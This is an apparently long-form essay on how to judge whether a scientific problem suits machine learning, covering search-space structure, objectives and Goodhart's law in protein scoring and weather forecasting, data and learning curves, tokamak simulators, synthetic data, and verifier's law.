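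Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* deals with a different obstacle, a simple pattern that no learner can find in a reasonable time. In public-key cryptography, Alice publishes a program that anyone can use to encrypt messages to her. An eavesdropper, Eve, can run it to collect unlimited pairs of coded and original text, which are perfect training data for decoding. The decoding rule is also short, because Alice's secret key makes it easy to compute. If Eve could learn the rule from examples, the code would be useless.

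Suppose an algorithm could learn any short logical formula, or any shallow circuit of a kind that resembles a simplified neural network, from examples drawn in any way, in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. From this they show that the same algorithm could break RSA encryption and factor certain large numbers. If either task is infeasible, as most experts believe but nobody has proved, no such algorithm exists, even one that only has to do slightly better than guessing.

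The result covers whole classes of rules, so many individual rules in a class may still be easy to learn. But it shows that a short description is not enough to make a pattern learnable.

### Problems that need no search

A problem can also suit machine learning without having a large search space. Griffin and colleagues put weather forecasting under modelling complex systems, separately from problems with large search spaces. GraphCast predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the previous two, without searching through combinations. If we counted all the possible states of the atmosphere as a search space, almost any problem with a detailed output would have a vast one.

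Their essay also gives the example of AlphaMissense, a DeepMind program that predicts whether a single-letter change in human DNA is likely to damage a protein. There are 71 million possible single-letter changes that replace one amino acid in a protein with another, few enough to list in full. The program assessed them all, classifying 57% as likely benign and 32% as likely harmful and leaving 11% uncertain. Human experts had confirmed about 0.1%. This search space is tiny compared with Go's, but the program was still useful because laboratory tests are slow.

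The director would therefore do better to ask whether the existing method can examine enough candidates, or produce answers without using too many resources. If it can't, the next step is to find out whether the problem has structure that a model can learn.

### How to look for structure

The easiest way to check for useful structure is to ask whether anything already solves the problem quickly. Proteins fold within milliseconds, so Hassabis infers that "some topology in the energy landscape" must guide them. Go masters choose good moves after looking at only a few. No known method inverts SHA-256 in practice, so there is no similar evidence that its search space has structure to exploit.

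A team can then test whether similar candidates score similarly by slightly altering a few hundred candidates and comparing the scores before and after. If a candidate and its altered version are no closer in score than two candidates picked at random, the scores can't guide a search. But the result depends on the choice of score. In the matrix game, scoring by the number of zeros would have made Strassen's first move look like a mistake. A failed test may also mean only that the team has described its candidates badly.

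The team should also train a simple model and check whether it beats chance on cases it has not seen. With 1,000 yes-or-no cases split evenly, guessing gets about 500 right, give or take 16, so a score of 600 is very unlikely to be luck. The team should then shuffle the training labels and train the model again. If it still does well, the test is flawed. A simple model can reveal a lot. Gerault and colleagues describe a study of Speck in which a network with one main processing layer did about as well as one with ten. Accuracy that keeps rising as the team adds data is another good sign.

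Symmetry can make a search space easier to learn even when it barely reduces the space's size. A Go position can appear in eight equivalent forms through rotation and reflection. Removing the duplicates cuts the number of positions only from 10^170 to about 10^169, which is too little to help a brute-force search, but a program can use the symmetry to learn about eight positions from every one it sees.

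Related proteins from other species also show which changes a protein can undergo and still work, and DeepMind built evolutionary and physical constraints into AlphaFold 2. But Levinthal doubted that a random sequence of 150 amino acids would fold into a single shape. Some of the search space's structure may therefore be specific to proteins that evolution has kept, so a team designing proteins unlike any in nature should repeat its checks on its designs.

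Beating chance may not be enough. On four rounds of SHA-256, Goncharov's network averaged 18 fewer wrong bits than random messages, but its best attempt out of 1,024 still had 86 wrong, which is useless to someone who needs an exact match. In drug screening, by contrast, a model that raises the number of useful compounds from 10 to 20 per 1,000 tested would halve the laboratory work for each success. The team should decide how large an advantage it needs before it looks at the results.

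## Testing whether the objective is clear and is the right one

Checking for structure requires a score, and so does the training that follows. Hassabis's second condition is a clear objective. The objective function is the quantity that training improves, while the metric is what people use to judge the results. The two often differ, though Hassabis's Nobel slide put "metric" in brackets after "objective function", as if they were the same. Either may be a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what scientists care about.

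Calling an objective "clear" makes four claims, and a team can check each of them:

- Someone can compute the score for any proposed answer, and two people who compute it get the same number.
- Experts in the field accept it as a fair measure of success.
- It ranks partial successes, so a somewhat better answer gets a somewhat better score.
- Improving the score improves what scientists want.

Inverting SHA-256 fails only the test of whether the score can measure partial success, because a near miss is no closer to the solution than a random guess. Whether the objective is the right one is usually the hardest to check, because that means comparing the score with a goal that nobody has expressed as a number.

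### A graded score for protein structures

CASP, the blind competition in protein structure prediction, ranks entries mainly by GDT_TS, short for Global Distance Test total score. Software lays the predicted structure over the measured one and counts the amino acids that fall within 1 ångström of their true place. It does the same for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, then averages the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

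If 60% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and 100% within 8, the score is the average of these percentages, 83.75.

Suppose CASP had instead called a prediction right only when every amino acid was within 1 ångström. This prediction and a random tangle would both score zero. If the team then improved its method so that 70% of the amino acids were within 1 ångström, the right-or-wrong score would still be zero, while GDT_TS would rise to 86.25. The wide thresholds make progress measurable for weak methods too. A poor prediction with 0, 5, 20 and 55% of its amino acids within the four thresholds scores 20, so even a team at that level can see whether a change helped.

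GDT_TS also limits how much one bad region can lower the score. A common alternative, root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), squares each amino acid's distance from its true place, averages the squares and takes the square root. If a prediction for a protein of 100 amino acids places 95 exactly right and a loose tail of five 30 ångströms away, its RMSD is 6.7 ångströms. A second prediction that puts every amino acid 5 ångströms off, in assorted directions, has a better RMSD of 5 ångströms. GDT_TS gives the first prediction 95 and the second 25, which is closer to how a biologist would judge them.

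CASP's assessors use the score but also allow for its weaknesses. If a protein has two halves joined by a hinge, a small error in the hinge angle can make a good prediction of both halves look bad. The Prediction Center's *Assessment of high accuracy modeling in CASP13* explains that CASP splits such proteins into parts and scores each one. According to *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, a report on the 2006 round, assessors of the hardest category used GDT_TS to draw up a shortlist but had to inspect the structures to settle the final ranking. That round also introduced a stricter version of GDT_TS, with thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, because the best predictions had become good enough to need finer distinctions.

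Whether a higher GDT_TS means a more useful structure depends on what the structure is for. In *Conservation of binding properties in protein models*, Egbert, Porter and colleagues (2021) took the five top-scoring predictions for each of 51 proteins from the 2016 round. They simulated where small molecules would bind to each predicted structure and to the measured one, then compared the patterns. They counted a prediction as keeping the binding properties if the correlation was at least 0.5, because nearly all pairs of separately measured structures of the same protein reach that level. Predictions needed a GDT_TS of about 80 to reach 0.5, and only about half of those above 80 did. For one protein, the top-ranked prediction had a GDT_TS of 70.65 but a correlation of −0.08, because a slightly misplaced loop filled the cavity where the molecules should have bound.

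These predictions predate AlphaFold, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current programs. But GDT_TS is a better measure for a biologist who wants the overall fold than for a chemist who wants a drug to fit a pocket.

### The double penalty in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters often measure error by squaring the difference between forecast and reality in each cell of a map, then adding up the squares. Suppose 10 mm of rain falls in cell A and none in its neighbour, cell B.

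| Forecast | Cell A (actual: 10 mm) | Cell B (actual: 0 mm) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, one cell off | 0 | 10 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| No rain | 0 | 0 | 100 + 0 = 100 |
| Blurred | 5 | 5 | 25 + 25 = 50 |

The forecaster who correctly predicted a downpour but put it in cell B instead of neighboring cell A gets the worst score of the three. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because the score penalizes the forecast once for missing the rain in A and again for predicting it in B. An emergency planner would much rather have this sharp forecast than the one with no rain.

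A program trained on squared error therefore learns to blur. If the rain is equally likely to fall in either cell, a sharp forecast scores 0 half the time and 200 the other half, for an average of 100. The blurred forecast scores 50 every time. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give the general rule. If real weather varies with a strength of 1, and a forecast has strength s and correlation ρ with reality, the expected squared error is

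s² + 1 − 2sρ,

which is smallest when s = ρ. With a correlation of 0.6, a forecast of realistic strength has an error of 0.8, and shrinking every feature to 60% of its natural strength cuts the error to 0.64. Small storms suffer most, both because they are harder to predict and because the same displacement costs them more. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) calculates that a 50 km shift costs a small storm system more than a thousand times as much squared error as it costs a planet-sized wave in the atmosphere.

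DeepMind's weather team knew about this problem from earlier work and did not rely on a single metric. Griffin and colleagues describe how the team first improved its model against a "progress metric" based on a few key variables, such as surface temperature. Once the model was good enough, the team moved to more than 1,300 metrics modelled on the European weather centre's own scorecard. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, report 1,380 metrics, covering 69 combinations of variable and altitude at 20 times over ten days. GraphCast had a lower error than the centre's best single forecast on 90.3% of them. It did worse mostly high in the stratosphere, where the training objective gave errors the least weight.

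GraphCast blurs its forecasts, unlike the equations behind the European centre's forecast. To check whether this explained the result, the team applied the best possible blur to both forecasts. GraphCast was still more accurate on 88.0% of the metrics.

Finally, they tested GraphCast on tasks they had not trained it for. They ran a cyclone-tracking program on its forecasts for 2018 to 2021 and found that its typical error in predicting a cyclone's path was lower than the European centre's, with a clear advantage from 18 hours to almost five days ahead. They also tested its forecasts of extreme heat and atmospheric rivers, the narrow bands of moisture that can cause floods.

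However, blurring mainly affects how strong a cyclone looks, not where it is, so GraphCast could pass a test on tracks while a fault in its objective made storms too weak. Subich and colleagues show a GraphCast forecast, made three and a half days ahead, in which winter storm Eunice is much too weak. They changed the training objective to score the strength of weather features separately from their position, then trained GraphCast a little further, which took about 26 days of work for one graphics processor. The smallest features it could represent at realistic strength shrank from 1,250 km across to 160 km, and it predicted cyclone strength and extreme winds better.

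### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical measure tends to become unreliable once a government uses it to set policy. The term "Goodhart's law" now covers any measure that stops tracking what it used to once it becomes a target. A proxy may agree well with the goal for all the answers people have produced so far, but optimising the proxy can lead to new kinds of answers, for which a high score may no longer mean that the goal has been met.

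GDT_TS has a weakness of this kind. A prediction gains points for each amino acid near its true place but loses none for crowding several into the same spot. If a program can't determine where each one belongs, squeezing them together makes some more likely to land close enough to count. Sadreyev, Shi and colleagues (2009), in *Structure similarity measure with penalty for close non-equivalent residues*, noticed unnaturally compressed regions in high-scoring CASP entries. When they shrank predictions for harder proteins slightly towards their centres, the structures became less realistic, but GDT_TS rose in 40% of cases.

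A proposed new score subtracts points for crowding, which GDT_TS can reward. The two scores still had a correlation of 0.99 when each was averaged over the ten best automated entries for each protein. Showing that a proxy correlates with a better measure on existing answers therefore shows little about what will happen once a program starts to optimise the proxy.

In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, ran the Virtual Cell Challenge, a contest to predict how cells respond to genetic changes. More than 1,200 teams submitted results, according to the institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. Shortly before the deadline, the participant gmdbioinformatics (2025) reported in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* that teams could multiply their scores by simple manipulations, such as increasing the variance of their predictions, and that random data treated this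 way sometimes scored higher than the top models. This is one participant's account, but the team that placed 14th also complained, in pablormier's *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*, that the field lacks robust metrics with biological meaning.

### Finding the gap before training

Before training a model, a team can check whether the objective matches the goal by using either the outputs of existing methods or correct answers that it has deliberately damaged.

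A test of the objective can start by asking experts to rank outputs without knowing where they came from. Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues (2021), in *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar*, did this for forecasts of rain over the next 90 minutes. They asked 56 forecasters at the Met Office, the UK's weather service, to compare forecasts from three unnamed methods, shown in random order, with what had happened and rank them. The forecasters put DeepMind's new method first in 88% of cases with medium rain and 89% with heavy rain. In a detailed case study, the new method and an older machine-learning method had similar standard scores, but 93% of the forecasters chose the new one. They called the older method's blurred forecast "too bland".

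Experts can favour a forecast because it looks realistic, so their ranking is not conclusive, but it takes little effort to collect. With 20 pairs of outputs, a score unrelated to the experts' judgement would agree with them on about 10 pairs, and on 15 or more only about 2% of the time. If the team's score agrees with the experts on only about 10, the team should find out why before it buys computing time.

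Next, someone, preferably not the person who designed the score, should spend a day trying to get a high score with an absurd answer. They could predict the same thing every time, average all past cases, shrink the output or rescale random numbers. In the rainfall example, a forecast of no rain anywhere would have exposed the problem in minutes.

The team should also give outputs with low, medium and high scores to the people who would use them, and see whether higher scores lead to better results. Egbert and colleagues did this with binding, and their threshold of 80 is more useful to a chemist than the ranking is. Several uses are worth testing, because cyclone tracks and cyclone strength gave different impressions of GraphCast.

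A team that finds a gap between the objective and the scientific goal can still pursue the problem. It can change the objective, or keep it for training and judge the results by other metrics. GraphCast, for example, was valuable even though it was trained on squared error. If experts can't agree even on which of two outputs is better, a better formula won't resolve the disagreement.

### When a field already has a shared score

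A director can avoid much of this work by choosing a field where researchers already compete on the same task. The linguist Mark Liberman called this the common task method. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues, 2025) follows the statistician David Donoho in listing three parts: public training data, competitors who all attempt the same task, and a referee who scores their entries on hidden test data.

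The referee matters because teams that score themselves can pick their best result. Kutz and colleagues trained a small network 1,000 times on a noisy curve, changing only its random starting point. Every run fitted the training data about equally well. On a wider range that included points outside the training data, the error ranged from about 29 to 185, with an average of 67. A team that reported only its best run would appear more than twice as accurate as its average run. They also note that many benchmarks for physical systems still let teams test themselves on data they can see. New benchmarks are appearing, such as *CTF4Nuclear* (2026), which covers fission and fusion reactors.

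Creating a common task takes more than a dataset and a formula. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method*, a guide for donors, points out that no single researcher can decide which metrics a community will use. Everyone benefits from a shared benchmark, but the people who build it get little credit, so few volunteer. The data may also be very expensive. The guide cites an estimate that recreating the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures on which AlphaFold trained, would cost $15 billion. CASP had this archive and a steady supply of unpublished structures to use as tests, but AlphaFold 2 still came 26 years after CASP was founded.

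A contest can move faster when the score is close to the goal. In the Vesuvius Challenge, launched in 2023 with more than $1 million in prizes, entrants used only scans to try to read a papyrus scroll that a volcano had carbonised in 79 CE. To win, they had to decipher at least 85% of four passages, which closely matched the classicists' goal of legible text. Three entrants trained programs that recovered more than 2,000 letters, about 5% of the scroll.

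Researchers who share a score may chase small gains on the leaderboard and neglect ideas that would take longer to produce results. Public test questions can also leak into a model's training data, so Griffin and colleagues recommend releasing new ones regularly. The biologist Erika DeBenedictis has proposed adding the ability to generate new data on demand, Renaissance Philanthropy reports, which helps to catch programs that have merely adapted to the old test. Mike Frumkin, who founded Google Accelerated Science, values this ability more than a fixed dataset because researchers may not find the right objective on the first attempt. In a field without an agreed score, a funder might therefore do better to pay for a laboratory that can run new tests each year than for one large dataset built around the first metric proposed.

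## Finding out whether there is enough data or a good enough simulator

Once a team trusts its score, it needs something for the program to learn from. Hassabis's third condition is plenty of data, an accurate and fast simulator, or both. How much data is enough depends on the problem. Data from 100 million cells can be too little for some questions in biology, while tens of thousands of weather maps were enough for GraphCast.

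A team can measure how many independent examples it has, how noisy they are, how well they cover the cases it cares about, and how fast the model's error falls as it adds examples.

### Counting examples

Two examples are independent if the program can learn something from the second that it couldn't have guessed from the first. The number of independent examples therefore depends on what the program has to predict. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public dataset Tahoe-100M has 100,648,790 cells but only 379 drugs. A program that has to predict the effect of a new drug has 379 examples to learn from. If it has to predict how a new kind of cell responds, it has one example per cell line, a few dozen in all.

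Averaging over four times as many cells halves the random error in a drug's measured effect, but the dataset still covers the same number of drugs.

A laboratory can estimate the noise by repeating some of its measurements. If two measurements of the same thing typically differ by 14 units, each is off by about 14/√2, or 10. Even a perfect program would then appear to be off by about 10.

To test coverage, a team should hold out whole groups of data. For example, if it wants predictions for new cell types, it should leave one cell type out of training and test on that. Splitting the data at random puts near copies of the test cases in the training set, which inflates the score. When Li and colleagues tested methods on unseen cell types, accuracy was lower for types less similar to those in training, and no method consistently did well.

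The count should include only data the team can get. Griffin and colleagues mention decades of unreleased data from publicly funded fusion experiments, and biodiversity datasets that go unused because of their licences.

### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how the error on unseen cases changes with the number of training examples, n. It often follows the formula

error = a·n^(−b) + c.

Here a sets the scale, b determines how quickly more data reduces the error, and c is the error that remains however much data the team adds. Measurement noise, missing inputs and the limits of the model all contribute to c. If c is zero, halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data. That is about 7 times for b = 0.35 and 1,024 times for b = 0.1, so the value of b can determine whether a project is feasible.

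To estimate the curve, the team sets aside a test set, trains on random subsets of, say, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 examples, and fits the formula. It should repeat each size with several different subsets, because one unusually good subset can distort the curve. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Training examples | Error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.0 | |
| 2,000 | 24.1 | 5.9 |
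| 4,000 | 20.0 | 4.1 |
| 8,000 | 17.1 | 2.9 |

Each doubling of the data reduces the error by about 0.71 times as much as the previous doubling did. Since 0.71 is 2^(−0.5), b is 0.5. If the reductions keep shrinking at that rate, all future ones will add up to about 7, so the error won't fall below about 10 with this method and this kind of data. Reaching an error of 12 would take 100,000 examples. At $100 each, the additional 92,000 would cost $9.2 million.

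A team that left out the floor and fitted a·n^(−b) alone would get b = 0.27 and predict an error of about 4.5 at a million examples, while the full formula gives 10.6. The two fits look similar over the small range the team has measured, so it can't tell from its four points which is right. An easy check is to use the smaller runs to predict the result of the largest one before running it.

Extrapolation can fail in other ways too. A program may do no better than guessing until it has enough examples, so a lack of early improvement doesn't prove that more data is useless. New data may differ from the old, for instance if researchers measured the easiest cases first. A team that keeps its model small may also mistake the model's limit for the limit of the data.

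A learning curve also applies only to the method that produced it. The archive of protein structures grew only modestly between 2018 and 2020, yet AlphaFold improved enormously because the team rebuilt the system. Anyone extrapolating from the 2018 version's curve would probably have greatly overestimated how many structures the field needed.

### Three collections of data

The genetic experiments in the last column below reduce the activity of a chosen gene and then measure the activity of thousands of others in each cell. The figures are for two of these screens, which *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* used to train GEARS, a deep-learning program.

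| | Protein structure | Global weather | Gene perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw size | About 170,000 measured structures by 2020 | About 58,000 global maps from 40 years, one every six hours | More than 170,000 cells in each screen |
| Independent examples | Fewer, since many proteins are close relatives | Fewer, since successive maps are alike, but each covers the whole planet | 1,092 genes in one screen, 1,543 in the other |
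| Noise | Low | Fairly low, though a numerical model fills gaps between observations | High in any single cell |
| Coverage | Broad, but weaker for proteins that are hard to crystallise | Every region, but few extreme events | One cell line per screen |

The protein data were unusually clean because, as Griffin and colleagues explain, journals made authors deposit their structures before publication and the archive's professional curators set standards for the deposits.

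Patterns also recur in proteins and weather. The same helices and sheets appear in unrelated proteins, and air obeys the same physics everywhere, so each example helps a model predict many others. But silencing one gene may reveal little about the effect of silencing another with a different function. This could explain why data on 1,092 genes is of limited use for predicting the effects of silencing others.

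### Gene perturbation

Several groups have trained large models on millions of cells, mostly unaltered ones, hoping the models would learn how genes depend on one another. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five of these models and two other deep-learning programs, including GEARS.

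They began with pairs of genes, using an earlier experiment that had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs. They trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, tested them on the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five random splits. The baseline adds the two genes' separate effects. If raising gene A lifts a third gene's activity by 2 units on a logarithmic scale and raising gene B lowers it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this baseline, which uses no data from pairs.

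Adding two genes' separate effects can't reveal the cases biologists find most interesting, in which the genes together do something unexpected. The researchers identified 5,035 such interactions out of 124,000 possible ones in the data. None of the models found them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells.

The second test used three other datasets and measured how well the models predicted the effects of perturbing genes that were not perturbed in the training data. The deep models were compared with two baselines. One always predicts the average of all the training perturbations. The other is a linear model that describes each measured gene and each perturbation with ten numbers and learns a 10×10 grid of weights connecting them. No deep model consistently beat either baseline.

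The researchers then changed the data that the linear model learned from. Descriptions of genes taken from models pretrained on unaltered cells helped only a little. Descriptions of perturbations learned from the same kind of experiment in a different cell line helped much more, and the linear model with these descriptions consistently beat everything else tested. The pretrained models had learned what cells look like from millions of examples, but the task was to predict how cells respond to an intervention.

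The team asked the models' developers to review its code, so careless use of the models is a less likely explanation. But it used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, and three of the models were not designed for this task. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports a similar result from Pfizer, using a different simple baseline.

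In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues (2025) argue that the scoring is at fault. A useful score should clearly separate an uninformative prediction, such as the average, from a nearly perfect one. They tested 13 scores on 14 datasets and found that common ones, including squared error, often don't. On the scores that did, deep models beat the average and the linear baselines, and sometimes beat addition on pairs.

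The objection has some merit. Many perturbations cause similar responses, so a model can score well by predicting the average. *AmbiModBench* (2026) points out that such a score can't show whether the model has learned anything about the particular gene. *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review, accepts that the metric partly explains why deep models and baselines appear to perform equally well.

Newer results also disagree. *PerturbDiff* (2026) reports a deep model that leads on nearly all of 12 metrics on two very large datasets and comes second on a smaller one. *The Delta Gap* (2026) finds that a trivial linear baseline beats every deep model it tested on data from one of the screens in the table. It also used the true answer to pick the most similar perturbations in the training data, then averaged their effects. The correlation with the measured changes was 0.59, compared with 0.21 when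 the program picked them without the true answer. Using the true answer inflates the 0.59, but the result suggests that the training data contain more information than current models extract, and that a better description of each gene might help as much as more cells.

Blind tests have had similarly mixed results. In the Arc Institute's 2025 challenge, almost every entry did worse than the baseline on average error, though entries had improved at telling perturbations apart. The winning team fed simple statistics from the training data into its deep model. A regression model first described in 1970 finished 15th, according to *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025), a post by Turbine, the company that entered it.

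For 2026, the institute withheld all perturbation data on the six cell lines used for testing. Illumina, a maker of DNA sequencing machines, announced that it had won using training data from more than 200 cell lines. Its press release doesn't compare the result with a baseline, so readers can't tell from it how useful the predictions are.

Data producers have started to increase the variety of their data. *Tahoe Therapeutics, Arc Institute, and Biohub Partner* (2026) announces a dataset of more than 120 million cells, only slightly larger than Tahoe-100M but with over four times as many perturbations. Xaira Therapeutics says that its model, trained on 25.6 million perturbed cells, improves with scale along a power law, as language models do. A funder should ask what the exponent is and which kind of new case it applies to, since those cells come from only seven biological settings.

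### Learning to control a tokamak in simulation

A tokamak holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Engineers usually design separate controllers for its coils and have to redo much of the work for each new plasma shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a single neural network to command all 19 coils of the TCV tokamak in Lausanne 10,000 times a second.

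Records of past experiments would not have been enough. Different coil voltages can produce the same plasma shape, so the records might not be varied enough to learn from, and there are few or no records of a new shape. Collecting better data on the machine would have required already having a good controller.

The team used a simulator from EPFL instead. It calculates how the coil voltages change the currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma, and finds the plasma shape at which magnetic force balances pressure. It doesn't model how heat and current spread through the plasma, and represents their profiles with simple curves. The simulator was accurate enough for controlling the plasma's position and shape, and fast enough to run many times. A team that wanted to maximise a reactor's power would need a simulator that also models how heat and current spread.

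The reward measured how far the plasma was from its targets for position, current and outline. The program converted each error to a score between 0 and 1, then combined the scores, giving most weight to the worst. Large errors of different sizes still earned slightly different scores, so the reward could distinguish between poor attempts early in training. Breaking an operating limit ended the attempt with a large penalty.

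Even this simulator was much slower than the games on which researchers usually train such programs, so the team ran 5,000 copies in parallel and used the new algorithm, maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, which needs less training data than many others. During training, a second, larger network evaluated the controller's choices. This network could run more slowly and store information from earlier measurements, while the controller had to produce each output within 50 millionths of a second. Training usually took one to three days.

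The problem became ripe only when the team had both the simulator and an efficient algorithm. Without the simulator, the algorithm could not have trained safely, and with a less efficient algorithm, training might have taken too long. The evidence for the algorithm's contribution comes mostly from DeepMind's own account, but the team did show that a smaller judging network without memory performed markedly worse.

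The finished controller ran on the machine without further training. In the basic test, the experimenters wanted to keep the current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and the outline within 2 centimetres. The typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. The network also held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds of the experiment. Degrave and colleagues say that existing methods could probably do this too after a great deal of engineering, so the main benefit was saving that work.

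### The gap between simulator and reality

A program trained in a simulator can fail on the real system because the simulator leaves something out or has a wrong parameter. Training makes this worse, because a program searching for high rewards will also find ones that exist only because the simulator is wrong.

The tokamak team narrowed the gap partly by adding to the simulator the sensor and power supply delays and noise it had measured on the machine. Delays matter a great deal here because in one of the plasmas, a vertical drift grew at a rate of 1,400 per second, so it nearly tripled in 0.7 milliseconds, the time in which the controller makes seven decisions.

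It also varied the plasma's resistance, pressure and current profile between training runs, over ranges taken from past experiments. The controller wasn't told the values, so it had to cope with all of them. Finally, the simulation stopped whenever the plasma entered conditions the simulator was known to represent badly, so the controller learned to avoid them.

The team can measure much of the gap between simulator and experiment before any training, by running the commands recorded in past experiments through the simulator and comparing its output with the instrument readings. If experimenters can tolerate an error of 2 centimetres in the position of the plasma's edge, a simulator that is typically 1 centimetre off may be good enough, but training should wait if it is 5 centimetres off. The team should also check where the errors occur, because a small average error can hide a region where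 the simulator is useless.

Replays cover only conditions that somebody has already tried. It therefore helps to run an existing controller in the simulator, write down the prediction, and then run the same controller on the machine. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) took this approach on the same tokamak in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*.

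The accuracy a team needs from a simulator depends on how the team will use it. A controller that receives new measurements 10,000 times a second can correct small errors as it runs, but a ten-day weather forecast has no new measurements to correct them with.

Language models now make simulators much quicker to write, but they add another source of error. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) reports that, on 72 problems from outside scientists, AI-written simulations succeeded 53% of the time, and 89% once a second program checked the mathematics. The paper's only author works at a company that develops the method. Such checks can confirm only that the code solves its equations correctly, so the team still needs the replays to find out whether the equations are the right ones.

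### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are examples that a program produces, and the tokamak controller trained only on them. They add information when they draw on something besides the learner's own guesses. The tokamak data drew on the laws of physics, and AlphaProof's practice problems drew on Lean's check of each proof.

AlphaFold 2 used protein sequences with no measured structure as a third source of training data. The team used a trained version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 of these sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on them together with the measured structures. They hid part of the input during this training so that the new network had to do more than copy the first one's predictions. The sequences were real, and keeping only the confident predictions removed many of the poor ones.

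One model's output can also be used to train a model for a different task. Griffin and colleagues describe AlphaProteo, a protein-design model trained on measured structures and more than 100 million structures predicted by AlphaFold 2. The predicted structures pass on what AlphaFold 2 learned, including any systematic errors.

Without an outside check, a model trained on synthetic data can learn the simulator's mistakes. Suppose a simulator always overestimates the binding strength of one family of molecules by 5 units. A model trained on a million of its outputs will learn to overestimate by 5 units as well. Random mistakes are less harmful because the model may average them out. If the team also tests the model on synthetic cases, the learning curve will fall smoothly towards zero while the real error stays at 5 units.

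The test set should therefore contain only real measurements. The team can train one model on its real data and another on real and synthetic data together, then compare their errors on that test set. It can also estimate how many synthetic examples are worth one real one. If adding 100,000 synthetic examples to 2,000 real ones lowers the error as much as 1,000 more real ones would, each additional real example is worth about 100 synthetic ones. That number usually rises as more synthetic data are added, so the team should measure it again before generating the next batch.

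## Working out what it costs to check an answer

Once a program has learned from data or a simulator, it can usually propose answers faster than people can test them, so progress then depends on how quickly answers can be checked. The proof assistant Lean can check many proofs in seconds, but a drug needs years of clinical trials, partly because a wrong answer can harm trial participants.

### Verifier's law

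The best-known discussion of how much work it takes to check an answer is *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025). Wei observes that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. However, adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and a new diet can be proposed in one sentence but takes years to test.

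His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five conditions:

- objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- fast: checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- scalable: many checks can run at the same time;
- low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution;
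- continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

A team that has tested its objective has already dealt with agreement, partial credit and whether the score matches the goal. It still has to work out how fast each check runs and how many it can run, because each check gives the program a training signal, much as each game of Go did for AlphaGo Zero. A one-second check running on 1,000 processors returns about 86 million scores a day, while a laboratory that tests 100 compounds a week returns 5,200 a year.

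Noise also increases the number of checks needed. If each check is off by about 10 points at random, the team would have to check two candidates that differ by 1 point about 800 times each to be reasonably sure which is better.

### Whether the law holds

Wei doesn't measure verifiability or ease of training, so "proportional" is a figure of speech. His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also points out that a hard-to-verify benchmark is unlikely to become popular. There are therefore few such benchmarks to compare with, so AI's record on benchmarks is consistent with the law but isn't a test of it.

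The words "possible to solve" are important because a problem can have answers that are easy to check but no solution. Anyone can instantly check whether a method multiplies 2×2 matrices with six multiplications, but mathematicians have proved that no such method exists. A proposed solution to inverting SHA-256 is also trivial to check, and that problem fails only the condition of continuous reward.

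Wei suggests getting around that failure by averaging right-or-wrong results over many examples. This helps a program that is sometimes right, because going from 3 successes in 100 to 5 is visible progress. A program with a one-in-a-million chance of success will almost certainly score 0 out of 100, even after that chance doubles.

If an easily checked problem stays unsolved, a defender of the law can always reply that it wasn't possible to solve, so the law is a poor way to predict whether any single problem will be solved. The five conditions are more useful as a list of things to improve, since a team can often make a check faster or less noisy before training a model.

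### How AlphaEvolve uses a cheap check

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, which he calls a clever form of guess-and-check. The user describes the problem, writes a simple starting program and supplies an evaluator, a piece of code that runs a program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It selects some of the better-scoring programs so far.
2. Language models write altered versions of them.
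3. The evaluator runs each new version and scores it.
4. The best versions join the pool for the next round.

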